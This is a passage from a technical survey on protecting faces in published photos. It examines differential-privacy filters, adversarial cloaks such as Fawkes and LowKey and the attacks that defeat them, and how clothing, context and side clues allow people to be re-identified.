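This proof has gaps even for pixels. Reilly and Fan acknowledge that the clustering step has no privacy guarantee, although it uses the private photo to decide which gray values to keep. The inequality also covers only samples that leave out the pixel where two neighboring images differ. The neighboring image couldn't have produced a sample that includes that pixel, so no finite ε applies. In the example, such samples have a probability of 19/200, or 9.5%, which should appear in the guarantee as a δ.

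Any step that depends on the photo needs its own protection. *Facial image publication with differential privacy* (2018) describes a filter that breaks the image of a face into waves with a Fourier transform, keeps some of them and adds Laplace noise to their strengths. It chooses which waves to keep with the exponential mechanism, a random selection rule that is itself differentially private. *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (2025) presents a version of DP-Pix that adapts the block size and noise to the complexity of each region. That filter's privacy guarantee has to cover the layout of the blocks as well as their values, because the layout also depends on the face.

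### Metric privacy

Metric privacy replaces the yes-or-no question of whether two images are neighbors with a distance *d* between them:

Pr[*A*(*I*₁) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^(ε·*d*(*I*₁, *I*₂)) · Pr[*A*(*I*₂) ∈ *O*]

The guarantee makes similar images hard to tell apart, but very different ones may remain easy to distinguish. If *d* is the distance between two face embeddings, the guarantee protects people with many lookalikes well, but not people with unusual faces. It is therefore weakest against an attacker with a short list of suspects who look nothing like each other.

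The value of ε also depends on the unit of distance. An ε of 0.1 with gray values from 0 to 255 is the same as an ε of 25.5 with gray values from 0 to 1, so values from different filters aren't comparable.

DP-Pix already has a guarantee of this kind, with *d* as the total difference between two faces' block averages. In Fan's test at ε = 0.1, each photo had 42 blocks and the noise scale was 159. If two faces differ by an average of 30 gray levels per block, the total difference is 1,260. A given output can then be up to exp(1,260/159), or about 2,700, times as likely to come from one face as from the other. The attack did no better than guessing at this setting, but the proof doesn't rule out a much more successful attack.

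DP-SVD, also by Fan, adds noise to components of the image. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a photo as a weighted sum of simple patterns:

*I* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern combines a column of numbers *u* with a row of numbers *v*, and *σ* is its weight. DP-SVD keeps the patterns with the largest weights, adds noise to those weights and rebuilds the picture. The metric guarantee covers the weights, but the patterns come from the private photo without noise.

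Reilly and Fan used a network trained on filtered photos of the 40 AT&T people to compare the filters. DP-Pix used 4-pixel blocks, and DP-SVD kept four patterns.

| ε | DP-Pix | DP Samp | DP-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 11% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 35% | 63% |
| 1 | 68% | 51% | 56% |
| 10 | 81% | 83% | 60% |

Accuracy on DP-SVD jumps to 58% at ε = 0.1 and then barely changes, although the noise at ε = 10 is a hundred times smaller. This is probably because the network can make out the unprotected patterns once the noise is small enough. More accurate weights then add little, and the discarded patterns limit how far accuracy can rise. The lower risk at high ε, which Reilly and Fan count in DP-SVD's favor, comes from discarding detail, not from the privacy guarantee.

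Other filters add noise to the numbers from which a face generator produces an image. *Differentially Private Imaging via Latent Space Manipulation* (2021) takes this approach and argues that DP-Pix needs so much noise that its images are of little use. The designer can limit each number to a fixed range *R* taken from public photos. Any two faces can then count as neighbors, because their numbers can each differ by at most *R*.

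This would protect whole faces, but the noise is again very large. With 512 numbers and a total ε of 2, the noise scale is 512*R*/2, or 256 times the full range of each number. The generator can still turn the result into a realistic face, which is an advantage over a grid of black and white blocks. However, that face is almost unrelated to the original. If the designer instead applies an ε of 2 to each number separately, the total ε is 1,024.

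### A bound that compares people

Mahloujifar and colleagues consider it too strict to require that any two faces be indistinguishable. They instead represent each person by *P*ₖ, the distribution of possible photos of that person across different angles and lighting. A filter *M* protects that person if *M*(*P*ₖ) overlaps heavily with the filtered photos of at least *N* others. This resembles k-anonymity, but requires approximate overlap instead of identical copies.

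They measure overlap by the Rényi divergence *D*_α, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The parameter α sets how much weight rare but revealing outputs get. For a version of DP-Pix with Gaussian noise of standard deviation *σ*, they give the bound

*D*_α(*M*(*P*ₖ), *M*(*P*ₗ)) ≤ α · *W*₂(*P*ₖ, *P*ₗ)² / *σ*²

*W*₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square distance within pairs when each photo of Ana is paired with one of Ben so that the pairs are as similar as possible. The bound is easier to interpret than an ε for pixels because it refers to people. Siblings who look alike have a small *W*₂, and doubling the noise divides the bound by four. But a publisher can't state the bound in advance as a guarantee, because it depends on photos the publisher doesn't have.

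The bound guarantees little privacy at the noise level they tested, where *σ* was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 10 gray levels. Suppose Ana's and Ben's photos always differ by 25 gray levels in each of 16 blocks. Even if *W*₂ counts only these block averages, the bound for α = 2 is 2 × 16 × 25²/10², or 200, which is too large to rule out an attacker who can tell them apart almost perfectly. In their test on handwritten digits with 4 × 4 blocks, the same noise reduced a retrained reader's accuracy only from 84% to 81%.

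The bound can also fail when α is above 1, because *W*₂ averages over photos, while the divergence depends heavily on the most revealing ones. Suppose each photo is a single gray value, 90% of Ben's photos have the same value as Ana's, and the other 10% are brighter by 10*σ*. Then *W*₂² is 10*σ*², and the bound for α = 2 is 20. The actual divergence of Ben's filtered photos from Ana's is ln(0.99 + 0.01 · e¹⁰⁰), or about 95. Using the largest distance between paired photos instead of the average would give a valid bound.

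### Why proven filters fail

A restoration attack by Todt and colleagues recovered many of the faces obscured by DP-Pix and DP Snow. They suggest that the proofs may be sound but cover pixels instead of people, or that their own adaptation of the filters to color may have broken the guarantee. Hanisch and colleagues, who also used color photos, state that the formal guarantees no longer apply to their versions.

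Color makes little difference to the privacy DP-Pix provides. Adding noise separately to the red, green and blue values triples the total ε, from 5 to 15 at Todt and colleagues' setting. The ε for a whole face rises from about 16,000 to 47,000, but both values are too large to limit an attacker. Fan's own test is even stronger evidence, because it used grayscale photos and the exact noise in the proof, and the attacker still identified 77.5% of the photos at ε = 1.

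DP Snow keeps its full guarantee on color images if it replaces all three values of a pixel together. When it turns half the pixels gray, any given pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden, which matches the proof. The attack succeeds because the remaining pixels are enough to recognize the person.

Todt and colleagues add that differential privacy assumes uncorrelated data, but the pixels of a face are strongly correlated. The differential privacy inequality holds for any data, but correlation affects what people can conclude from it, because an attacker can guess a grayed-out pixel from its neighbors even if the filter reveals nothing about that pixel directly.

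The implementation is a more serious concern for DP Samp, whose proof was incomplete even for grayscale images. DP Samp still resisted both Todt and colleagues' restoration and Hanisch and colleagues' retrained network better than DP-Pix and DP Snow did. Because the settings differed, these results don't show that DP Samp is the better filter, but they do show that the quality of a filter's proof is a poor guide to how well the filter hides a face.

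A re-identification score measures whether the attacks tried can identify the person, which is what a publisher cares about. The differential privacy proof covers all attackers, but for these filters it limits only what they learn about a few pixels. A low score at a small ε, such as Fan's 3.8%, is therefore empirical evidence about the attacks tried, and the filter's differential privacy does not prove that other attacks would score as low.

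If a guarantee covers whole faces, a re-identification score can also reveal mistakes in it. With ε = 2 and 40 equally likely suspects, an attacker given one photo of each person should correctly name at most 16% of them on average. If a test on many photos finds 30%, either the proof or the program is wrong. For example, the program might calculate the noise for gray values from 0 to 1 but add it to values from 0 to 255.

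## Adversarial cloaking: Fawkes, LowKey and later methods

Blurring, averaging and noise protect people by removing or obscuring facial detail. A cloak leaves almost all of that detail in place and instead causes the recognizer to make errors. This is possible because patterns that people barely notice can strongly affect a neural network's output. But since the picture still contains the identifying detail, the protection lasts only as long as the cloak works against whichever recognizer the attacker chooses.

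### Cloaking the gallery or the probe

Poisoning means cloaking photos that may end up in an attacker's gallery. Suppose Ana cloaks every picture she posts, and a face search company collects them under her name. If a stranger later photographs her on the street, that photo is uncloaked, but it should fail to match because the gallery holds misleading embeddings for her.

Evasion means cloaking the probe. Here the gallery contains clear photos of Ana, and the stranger searches it with a cloaked picture of her.

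The table uses the two-number embeddings from the first section, with Ben at (0, 1) and Carla at (−0.6, 0.8). The cloak moves Ana's photos to the opposite side.

| Ana's gallery photo | Probe of Ana | Similarity to Ana | Similarity to Ben | Similarity to Carla | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (1, 0) | Clear (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Ana |
| Cloaked (−0.8, −0.6) | Clear (0.8, 0.6) | −1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Ben |
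| Clear (1, 0) | Cloaked (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.28 | Carla |
| Cloaked (−0.8, −0.6) | Cloaked (−0.6, −0.8) | 0.96 | −0.80 | −0.28 | Ana |

The cloak works when only the gallery photos are cloaked (poisoning) or only the probes are (evasion), but it fails when both are. It pushes all of Ana's photos toward the same wrong place, so they stay close to one another and still match. An evaluator who cloaks both gallery and probes would therefore call the cloak useless, although it protects Ana from the stranger on the street. Hanisch and colleagues' benchmark cloaked both, so its high recognition rates for Fawkes don't measure the protection Fawkes was designed to give.

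A poisoning test can also overstate how well a cloak works for evasion. The attacker in such a test usually has no uncloaked photos of the user, but evasion only matters if the attacker has some.

### How Fawkes computes a cloak

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, presented a poisoning tool that people run on their own photos before posting them. It works in three steps:

1. Pick some random people from a public photo collection and choose the one whose embeddings are least like the user's.
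2. Pair each of the user's photos *x* with a random photo *x*_T of that target person.
3. Search for a small change *δ* that moves the embedding of *x* toward that of *x*_T.

If Φ is the network that computes embeddings, the third step minimizes

distance(Φ(*x*_T), Φ(*x* + *δ*)), with visible change below *ρ*

The researchers measured visible change with DSSIM, an index of how much the local structure of two pictures differs, and set *ρ* to 0.007. The target person doesn't have to be in the attacker's gallery. If Ana's cloaked photos are far from her real embedding, somebody else is probably closer to it, as Ben is in the table.

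Fawkes is less effective against an attacker with a short list of suspects. When the recognizer chose between only two people, Fawkes protected 68% of the user's clear photos, compared with more than 99% when it chose among more than six.

Users don't know which network the attacker has, so they compute the cloak against a known one and hope it transfers, meaning it also fools other networks. Fawkes cloaks transferred poorly until Shan and colleagues first trained the user's network to ignore small changes. A cloak has to alter more general features to fool such a network. These "robust" cloaks protected at least 95% of photos when the attacker used a different network.

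They also tested three commercial services, using 82 photos of one of the paper's co-authors. They enrolled 50 cloaked photos and searched with the other 32, which were uncloaked. The table shows how often each service failed to identify the co-author.

| Service | Ordinary cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

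The 100% success against all three services was measured only with robust cloaks, on one person, in 32 searches. A service that recognized 9% of such photos would still miss all 32 about one time in 20.

Uncloaked photos in the gallery quickly weaken the protection. If more than 15% of the user's gallery photos were uncloaked, the success rate fell below 39%. Shan and colleagues proposed adding a second account under a false name, with pictures of another person that Fawkes has cloaked so that their embeddings resemble the user's real one. The recognizer then tends to give the false name. With this decoy, the success rate stayed above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's photos were uncloaked.

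Blurring the cloaked photos, adding noise or compressing them didn't give the attacker a useful way around the cloak. A network trained much more heavily to ignore small changes cut protection to 64%. A more visible cloak restored protection to 100%, but the user would have to know they needed one before posting the photo.

### LowKey's larger test

In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) objected to several parts of this evaluation. The commercial tests used a gallery of only 50 images. Most of the other experiments used classifiers trained to choose among a fixed set of people, while large face search systems compare embeddings from a network trained in advance. Shan and colleagues also counted only the top match, although police often work through a list of candidates.

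LowKey, their own tool, moves each photo's embedding away from the original instead of toward a target. Apart from scaling factors, it maximizes

average over four networks of [*D*(*x*, *x*′) + *D*(*x*, blur(*x*′))] − *α* · visible change(*x*, *x*′)

where *x*′ is the cloaked photo and *D* is the squared distance between two embeddings. The four networks make it more likely that the cloak transfers. The blurred copy ensures that the cloak doesn't depend on fine noise that an attacker could smooth away. LowKey also runs face detection and alignment on every trial version of the photo, because a commercial service will do the same.

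Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on FaceScrub. They cloaked the gallery photos of 100 randomly chosen people and searched with clear photos of them. For Amazon, the gallery also included FaceScrub's distractor images, of which the full set has a million. Microsoft's gallery held only the 530 known people. These are the shares of searches that found the right person:

| Service and measure | Clear gallery photos | Cloaked with Fawkes | Cloaked with LowKey |
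|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, rank 1 | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, rank 1 | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes may have done so much worse here because the two tests counted matches differently. As Shan and colleagues describe it, Amazon's service returned a match only if the similarity exceeded a threshold, whereas Cherepanova and colleagues ranked the gallery, so a weak match still counted if it was the best one. The small gallery in the earlier test probably doesn't explain the difference, since additional people should help a poisoning cloak. Cherepanova and colleagues also ran Fawkes at its highest setting, but on many people instead of one, and presumably in a version older than the major update of April 2021.

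LowKey's own results were weaker on full-size photos. In a test with ten people, Amazon's face recognition found the right person among its top 50 matches in 32.5% of searches, even with the strongest cloak. Reducing the number of gallery photos per person from about 17 to five lowered this to 11%, so posting fewer pictures also made people harder to identify.

LowKey also doesn't always stop a recognizer from matching a cloaked photo to its original. *AuraMask* (2026) reports that ArcFace still matched 97.4% of such pairs, VGGFace 97.0% and FaceNet 47.0%. Since LowKey is designed to maximize the distance between the two photos' features, the result suggests that its success depends heavily on the photos, recognizer and threshold.

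Both tools leave visible marks. Fawkes can leave lines or a mustache-like mark on a face, and LowKey adds spots and changes the skin texture. When Cherepanova and colleagues made LowKey's changes slightly smaller, Amazon's top-50 rate on the original test rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. They suggest that it may be impossible to fool the best recognizers without visible changes.

### Retraining on cloaked photos

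In these tests, the attacker mostly used an existing recognizer. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested attackers who respond to the cloaks, again using FaceScrub's 530 celebrities. In each run, one person cloaked all of their gallery photos while everyone else's stayed uncloaked, and the attacker searched with other, uncloaked photos of that person. The researchers repeated this with 20 people.

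Their adaptive attacker doesn't need to understand how the cloaks work. Fawkes and LowKey were public, so anyone could run photos of other people through them and train a network to give the clear and cloaked versions similar embeddings. The researchers did this with photos of 265 people, using the original Fawkes (version 0.3), Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey, then tested the network on people it hadn't trained on.

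Before retraining, the network misidentified 55–77% of a cloaked user's clear photos, compared with 8% for people who hadn't cloaked their photos. After retraining, its error rate for cloaked users was no higher than for the average person, whichever tool they had used. The attacker needed cloaked photos of only 50 people to train the network against Fawkes 1.0.

Making a neural network resist adversarial changes to images is usually hard because the opponent can compute new changes against the improved network. With cloaking, the user has already posted the photo, so the network has to resist only one fixed kind of change.

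Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also trained a detector on uncloaked and cloaked photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. It found 99.8% of the photos cloaked by LowKey or by Fawkes at its strongest setting, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. Even at Fawkes's weakest setting, it classified 99.1% of photos correctly. A detector trained only on Fawkes was 99.4% accurate on LowKey, but one trained on LowKey missed more than half of the Fawkes photos.

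These tests contained equal numbers of clear and cloaked photos. If only one in 1,000 photos online were cloaked, a detector with the same error rates would flag about two clear photos for every cloaked one. An attacker could still discard the flagged photos and keep the rest. A single flag would be weak evidence that someone uses a cloak, but ten flags on the same person's photos would be strong evidence.

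### Waiting for a better recognizer

The oblivious attacker does nothing to counter cloaks, but keeps the collected photos and later runs a newer recognizer on them. The table shows how often several networks, none of them trained on cloaks, misidentified uncloaked photos of the user.

| Recognizer | User's gallery photos | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Clear | 8% |
| WebFace | Fawkes or LowKey | 55–77% |
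| Celeb1M | Fawkes 1.0 | 100% |
| Celeb1M | Half Fawkes 0.3, half Fawkes 1.0 | 6% |
| CLIP, unmodified | LowKey | 29% |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | LowKey | 16% |

Fawkes 0.3 substantially raised the error rate only for WebFace, the network its cloaks were computed against. Fawkes 1.0 also fooled several older recognizers, but not MagFace, which came out in March 2021, a month before that version of Fawkes.

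LowKey still worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, a general image network from OpenAI, that the researchers had adapted to faces. That version misidentified about 8% of uncloaked photos. LowKey doubled the error rate, but 84% of searches still succeeded.

The CLIP result is weaker evidence that an attacker can simply wait for newer recognizers. Fully adapting CLIP to faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. The researchers recovered much of that resistance by blending the adapted network with the original, a technique others had developed to make networks more robust in general. A newer recognizer therefore won't necessarily defeat a cloak, but an attacker can succeed by finding one that does.

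Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found a similar trend in ordinary object recognition. They computed adversarial changes that reduced top-5 accuracy from 93% to zero for four networks from 2015 or earlier. On the altered pictures, a network from December 2015 that was not used to compute the changes reached 36%, and one from October 2020 reached 86%.

A face search company could handle a few cloaks without lowering accuracy for everyone by using its most accurate recognizer first and switching to one more resistant to cloaking only when the best match is weak. Fawkes and LowKey tend to move the embeddings of cloaked photos away from everyone's, so a clear photo of a cloaked user usually has no close match. With MagFace as the first recognizer, this system was at least as accurate on clear photos as MagFace alone, and it used the second recognizer for less than 2% of them.

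### Why a published cloak can't keep up

These experiments support a more general argument about timing. A user has to choose a cloak before posting a photo and can't change it on a copy that an attacker has saved, but the attacker can try every recognizer that comes out later. Faces change slowly enough that a photo from age 20 can still identify someone at 30, so the cloak has to work against recognizers released many years after the photo was posted. If each new recognizer independently had a 20% chance of defeating an old cloak, the cloak would have an 11% chance of surviving ten of them.

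Switching to a better cloak doesn't fix this, because the older photos are still in the gallery. In the table's Celeb1M results, Fawkes 1.0 alone gave complete protection, but the error rate was only 6% for someone who switched to it from Fawkes 0.3 after posting half of their photos.

Even a cloak that fooled every future recognizer would come too late for most people, because uncloaked photos of them are already online. In a nearest-match search, an uncloaked probe only has to be close to one uncloaked gallery photo, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one such photo was enough to defeat the current cloaks. An attacker could also defeat the decoy accounts by using only photos posted before the first cloaking tools came out.

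Shan and colleagues had warned that a later workaround could expose photos that users had already cloaked, and they called Fawkes a first step that was not future-proof. They also expected cloaks to keep pace with recognizers, and released Fawkes 1.0 to target a newer network. That update can protect new photos, but not the copies an attacker already has. Cherepanova and colleagues had warned that specially built recognizers might get around LowKey, and they advised its users to remain cautious about what they post.

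A cloak can still be useful if the attacker relies on an ordinary search service or the danger is short-lived. A protester, for example, may mainly care about the next few weeks. The greater risk is that people will expect the protection to last and post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

In live evasion, the user can have the advantage of choosing last. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) presents patterns to wear on the face, which a person can choose after learning which recognizer a camera uses. If the camera's owner keeps the recording, however, an attacker can regain this advantage by searching it with a later recognizer.

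### Later cloaks and the photos recognizers receive

Most cloaks since 2021 are designed for evasion. TIP-IM moves a photo's embedding toward another person's and is meant to keep the picture looking natural. Chameleon uses a neural network to generate a mask for each user. Adv-Makeup, AMT-GAN and DiffAM disguise the misleading changes as makeup.

Papers on such cloaks often report success rates above 90%. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined, mostly by reading the released code, how the figures for 13 methods were obtained, and found two problems.

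The measured protection of a cloak depends partly on how the evaluator prepares the photo. Recognizers in real use find the face, align it and crop it, but many evaluators shrank the whole photo to the recognizer's input size. Parlayıcı and colleagues tried both procedures on the same photos, cloaked with MI-FGSM, a standard method that changes pixels in small steps to move the embedding. Protection fell from 54.8% with whole photos to 24.3% with aligned faces. Protection from a more elaborate cloak of their own fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. On three modern recognizers that were not used to compute the cloaks, MI-FGSM lost at least 90% of its measured protection.

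Alignment leaves the perturbation in the face but resamples the pixels, which disturbs the pattern. Computing the cloak with alignment included, as LowKey does, largely solves the problem. TIP-IM was the only one of the 13 methods whose evaluation aligned faces, and the usual procedure understated its protection by 25 percentage points. Testing every method with the same unrealistic procedure can therefore overstate the protection of some, understate that of others and rank them in the wrong order.

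The second problem is that the thresholds were too low for whole photos. Ten of the 13 methods used the same four thresholds, which date from 2021 and should give a false accept rate of 1%. On whole photos, they accepted 2.3–5.4% of pairs of photos of different people. A threshold that is too low makes it harder for a cloaked photo to avoid matching its own subject, but easier for it to match somebody else.

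Many makeup papers mainly report impersonation, the share of cloaked photos that match a chosen target person. But a photo can match both the target and its real subject. If Ana's cloaked photo has a similarity of 0.4 to the target and 0.7 to her own clear photo, both matches pass a threshold of 0.3. The impersonation succeeds, but a search would still rank Ana first.

### Twelve methods against three recognizers

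In October 2026, Wei and colleagues published a larger comparison in *How Private is Private?* and introduced HiFD, a combined score for privacy, usefulness and image quality. They applied 12 methods to 99,928 images of 2,069 people and compared each altered face with its own original, using ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace together. An alteration counts as successful if the similarity falls below the threshold. The embedding score is (1 − average similarity)/2, so 0 means no change and 0.5 means the two embeddings are unrelated on average.

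| Method | Type | Embedding score | Success at 1% FAR | Success at 0.1% FAR | Success at 0.01% FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | Cloak | 0.500 | 85.9% | 93.5% | 97.1% |
| TIP-IM | Cloak | 0.496 | 85.6% | 93.0% | 96.7% |
| CIAGAN | Generated face | 0.450 | 83.9% | 95.9% | 98.7% |
| Chameleon | Cloak | 0.239 | 18.8% | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| WeakenDiff | Diffusion | 0.222 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| G²Face | Generated face | 0.210 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
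| DiffAM | Makeup | 0.159 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| AMT-GAN | Makeup | 0.156 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Cloak | 0.134 | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD | Cloak | 0.113 | 7.8% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| DeID-rPPG | Generated face | 0.013 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adv-Makeup | Makeup | 0.012 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a false accept rate of 0.1%, only three methods de-identified 93–96% of faces. Seven others de-identified at most 27%, and two protected nobody. All three makeup methods failed almost completely. Wei and colleagues suggest that DiffAM failed because it was trained to fool four older recognizers and its changes transfer poorly to newer ones.

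The embedding score and the success rate rank some methods differently. WeakenDiff has a higher embedding score than MI-FGSM, but MI-FGSM protected 80 times as many faces at 0.1% FAR. WeakenDiff lowered the average similarity to about 0.56, still far above the threshold of 0.247. MI-FGSM's average similarity was higher, at about 0.73, but its success rate barely changed between the three thresholds. About 8% of its faces were therefore protected strongly enough to fall below even the lowest threshold, while nearly all the rest stayed above the highest, a split that the average doesn't show.

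The methods also succeed more often at stricter false accept rates, because the match threshold is higher. The 1% column is most relevant to a publisher worried about an investigator who reviews weak matches. At that rate, even the best methods left about one face in seven exposed.

Wei and colleagues didn't retrain the recognizers on altered faces, so their success rates may overstate protection against an attacker who does. The rates may also understate protection against an attacker who has only other photos of the person, because matching an altered face to its own original is easier than matching it to a different photo. Protection also varied by recognizer. At 0.1% FAR, TIP-IM protected 97.0% of faces from ArcFace but only 86.8% from AdaFace.

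The two cloaks that worked were easy to see. In a small study, 22 volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how likely each picture was to be a real, unedited photo. TI-DIM averaged 1.3 and TIP-IM 1.6, compared with 3.3 for unaltered pictures. MI-FGSM and PGD looked about as natural as the unaltered pictures but protected only 8% of faces. At the settings tested, none of the five cloaks was both effective and hard to notice, which fits Cherepanova and colleagues' suspicion.

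### Recent adaptive tests and secret keys

Some recent studies test cloaks against more than an ordinary recognizer. *AEGIS* (2025) presents a cloak for 3D avatars and tests it against 49 image transformations, including compression, denoising and GFPGAN, a network that restores damaged faces. With one version of the cloak, a recognizer matched only 4.8% of the transformed pictures on average, and 15.0% after the sequence of cleaning steps that weakened the cloak most. This is good evidence that the cloak withstands standard editing tools, but those tools weren't trained on AEGIS pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained their attacker on the cloaks it faced, and Todt and colleagues partly reversed Fawkes with a restoration network trained the same way.

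In *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried such attacks on Chameleon. The cloak worked well against ordinary recognition, but most of the restoration methods they tested made the cloaked faces much more similar to the originals. The most effective method was a network trained on matching pairs of cloaked and uncloaked photos.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mentioned that giving each user a secret source of randomness might defend against attackers who train on cloaks. If every user's cloak were different enough, a network trained on other people's cloaks might not learn to resist Ana's. They left the design of such a cloak as an open problem.

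Fawkes draws its candidate targets at random and computes a different cloak for each photo, yet that much randomness did not stop a network trained on some users' cloaks from defeating everyone else's. Keeping a secret did help in Srivastava and colleagues' voice tests, where an attacker who had to guess each speaker's personal target voice did badly. But those conversions replaced the voice, while a cloak leaves the face visible, so the attacker doesn't have to guess Ana's secret if a network can learn to ignore all cloaks of that kind.

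Zhang and colleagues' own method, ARFP, comes closer to the proposal. The user's secret key and a random number control how a neural network alters the photo, and the right key can also restore the original. During training, a second network tries to restore the faces without the key, and ARFP learns to make this difficult.

In a test with ten people and eight recognizers, ARFP prevented an average of 95.9% of matches. It also kept the similarity to the original lower than Chameleon did under the same restoration attacks. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence about the attacks they tried, not as a guarantee. They assume the attacker has no access to the user's key or the tool's inner workings. If ARFP were a public app, however, an attacker could protect thousands of photos with random keys and train a recognizer on the results. This would directly test whether secret keys prevent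 an attacker from using what one person's cloak reveals to defeat another's.

Even if ARFP passed, its secret would stop only attackers who learn from other people's cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that an attacker who waits for a better recognizer doesn't need to learn anything about cloaks.

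## What a face recognition score leaves out

Even a cloak that fooled every future recognizer would hide only the face. People and software can also identify someone by clothes, build, companions, surroundings or a caption. Most re-identification tests ignore these clues, often because researchers crop each photo to the face first.

### Recognizing people whose heads are hidden

*Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh et al., 2016) measured how well software can name people in photo albums when it can't see their heads. The test used Flickr photos of about 600 people. The software had an average of ten tagged photos of each person and had to name that person in other photos. It combined features of the head, the body and the surrounding scene. It also compared the people within each album and tended to give the same name to two who looked like the same person.

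| Heads | Tagged photos from the same event | Tagged photos from other days |
|---|---|---|
| All visible | 86.4% | 51.1% |
| All blacked out | 71.3% | 23.9% |

A black box reveals nothing about the face, so a face recognition test would give a perfect privacy score in both columns of the last row. Yet the software named most people at the same event, where they usually wore the same clothes. On other days, its accuracy was 12 times that of always naming the most frequently pictured person. The software's networks are a decade old and used only the pictures, without dates, locations or comments.

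Hiding the head in a single photo protects even less. If Ana blacks out her face in one party photo but not in another, her green dress can link the two, and the second photo shows who she is. In a preliminary test where only the head in question was hidden, comparing people within an album raised accuracy across days from 15% to 39%. Oh and colleagues conclude that a user gains more by having no tagged photos from an event than by blacking out their head in all of them.

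In person re-identification, a related task, software uses the whole body to find the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* tested six programs on five image collections. Blurring the faces lowered average rank-1 accuracy only from 66.7% to 65.5%, and retraining on blurred pictures raised it to 66.3%. Blacking out the faces made little more difference. On one collection, the best program's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.6%.

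The researchers welcomed this result because blurred collections are still useful for developing tracking software. They also concluded that blurring makes such collections safe to release. But the same result means that a tracker can follow pedestrians from camera to camera almost as well as it could without the blurring. If one of those cameras watches a gate where a pedestrian shows identification, the tracker can attach a name to that person's whole route.

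The drop is small partly because many faces were tiny or turned away, so anonymizing them removed little identifying information, and because the face detector missed about 10% of the faces in several collections. People also rarely change clothes between two cameras at an airport, so the study doesn't show that software could find the same people a week later.

### Replacing the whole person

In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these other clues from street photos. An AI model first describes each person's pose, build and actions, and the system picks new clothing colors at random. A diffusion model then generates a new person in the same pose. To test the system, they trained a program on unaltered pictures and used clear pictures of 700 people to search an anonymized gallery.

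| Gallery | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 62.4% |
| FADM, another diffusion method | 33.4% |
| Aufschläger and colleagues' method | 16.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 9.4% |
| DeepPrivacy2, a generator that replaces whole bodies | 8.6% |

The new method reduced accuracy by almost three quarters, to 16.9%, which is still more than 100 times chance. The blur presumably covered much more than the face, since blurring only faces had barely lowered accuracy on the same collection in the earlier study.

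Blur looks safer than the new method here against an attacker who didn't retrain on anonymized pictures. A parrot attack, which includes that retraining, might reverse the order, because the program could learn to use the rough clothing colors that blur keeps and the new method replaces. Aufschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that acquaintances may still recognize someone by the pose and build that their method preserves.

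In a second step, several AI agents search the rest of the picture for identifying details. In 1,525 street photos, they found 1,107 details that the first step missed, mostly markings on vehicles and text on signs. But on a separate collection where people had marked everything private, including faces and bodies, the system found only 26% of the marked area.

The surroundings can also reveal where someone is. Aufschläger and colleagues cite tests in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, placed 99% of users' photos in the right metropolitan area from clues such as architecture and street layout. When it could also search the web and zoom in, its median error on photos of people at private homes was 1.1 km.

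### How side information shortens the list

In an invented example, a company with 1,000 employees posts a photo in which one person's face is anonymized. The attacker knows that the person works there. The anonymization is good but imperfect, so the altered face is *L* = 10 times as likely to have come from the right employee as from any given colleague. If *N* candidates are otherwise equally likely, the probability that the right one is behind the altered face is

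*L* / (*L* + *N* − 1)

Each row of the table adds a clue to those above it.

| Clue | Candidates left | Chance without the face | Chance with the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at the company | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| The caption names the Lisbon office | 80 | 1.3% | 11% |
| The person wears a running club shirt | 12 | 8.3% | 48% |
| Two club members stand next to the person, faces visible | 10 | 10% | 53% |
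| The person is very tall | 3 | 33% | 83% |

The face and four ordinary clues together identify the person with a probability of 83%, although a face recognition test on all 1,000 employees would suggest good protection, with an accuracy of about 1%. Removing every trace of identity from the face would lower the probability only to 33%, and one more clue could still be enough to identify the person.

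The calculation assumes that the clues are correct. If the person borrowed the shirt, the attacker has ruled out the right employee and may accuse somebody else.

Researchers can test short lists of candidates, but they can't know which clues an attacker will have. A publisher can often judge this better, and can crop the photo, remove the caption or leave the photo out.

### Viewers who know the person

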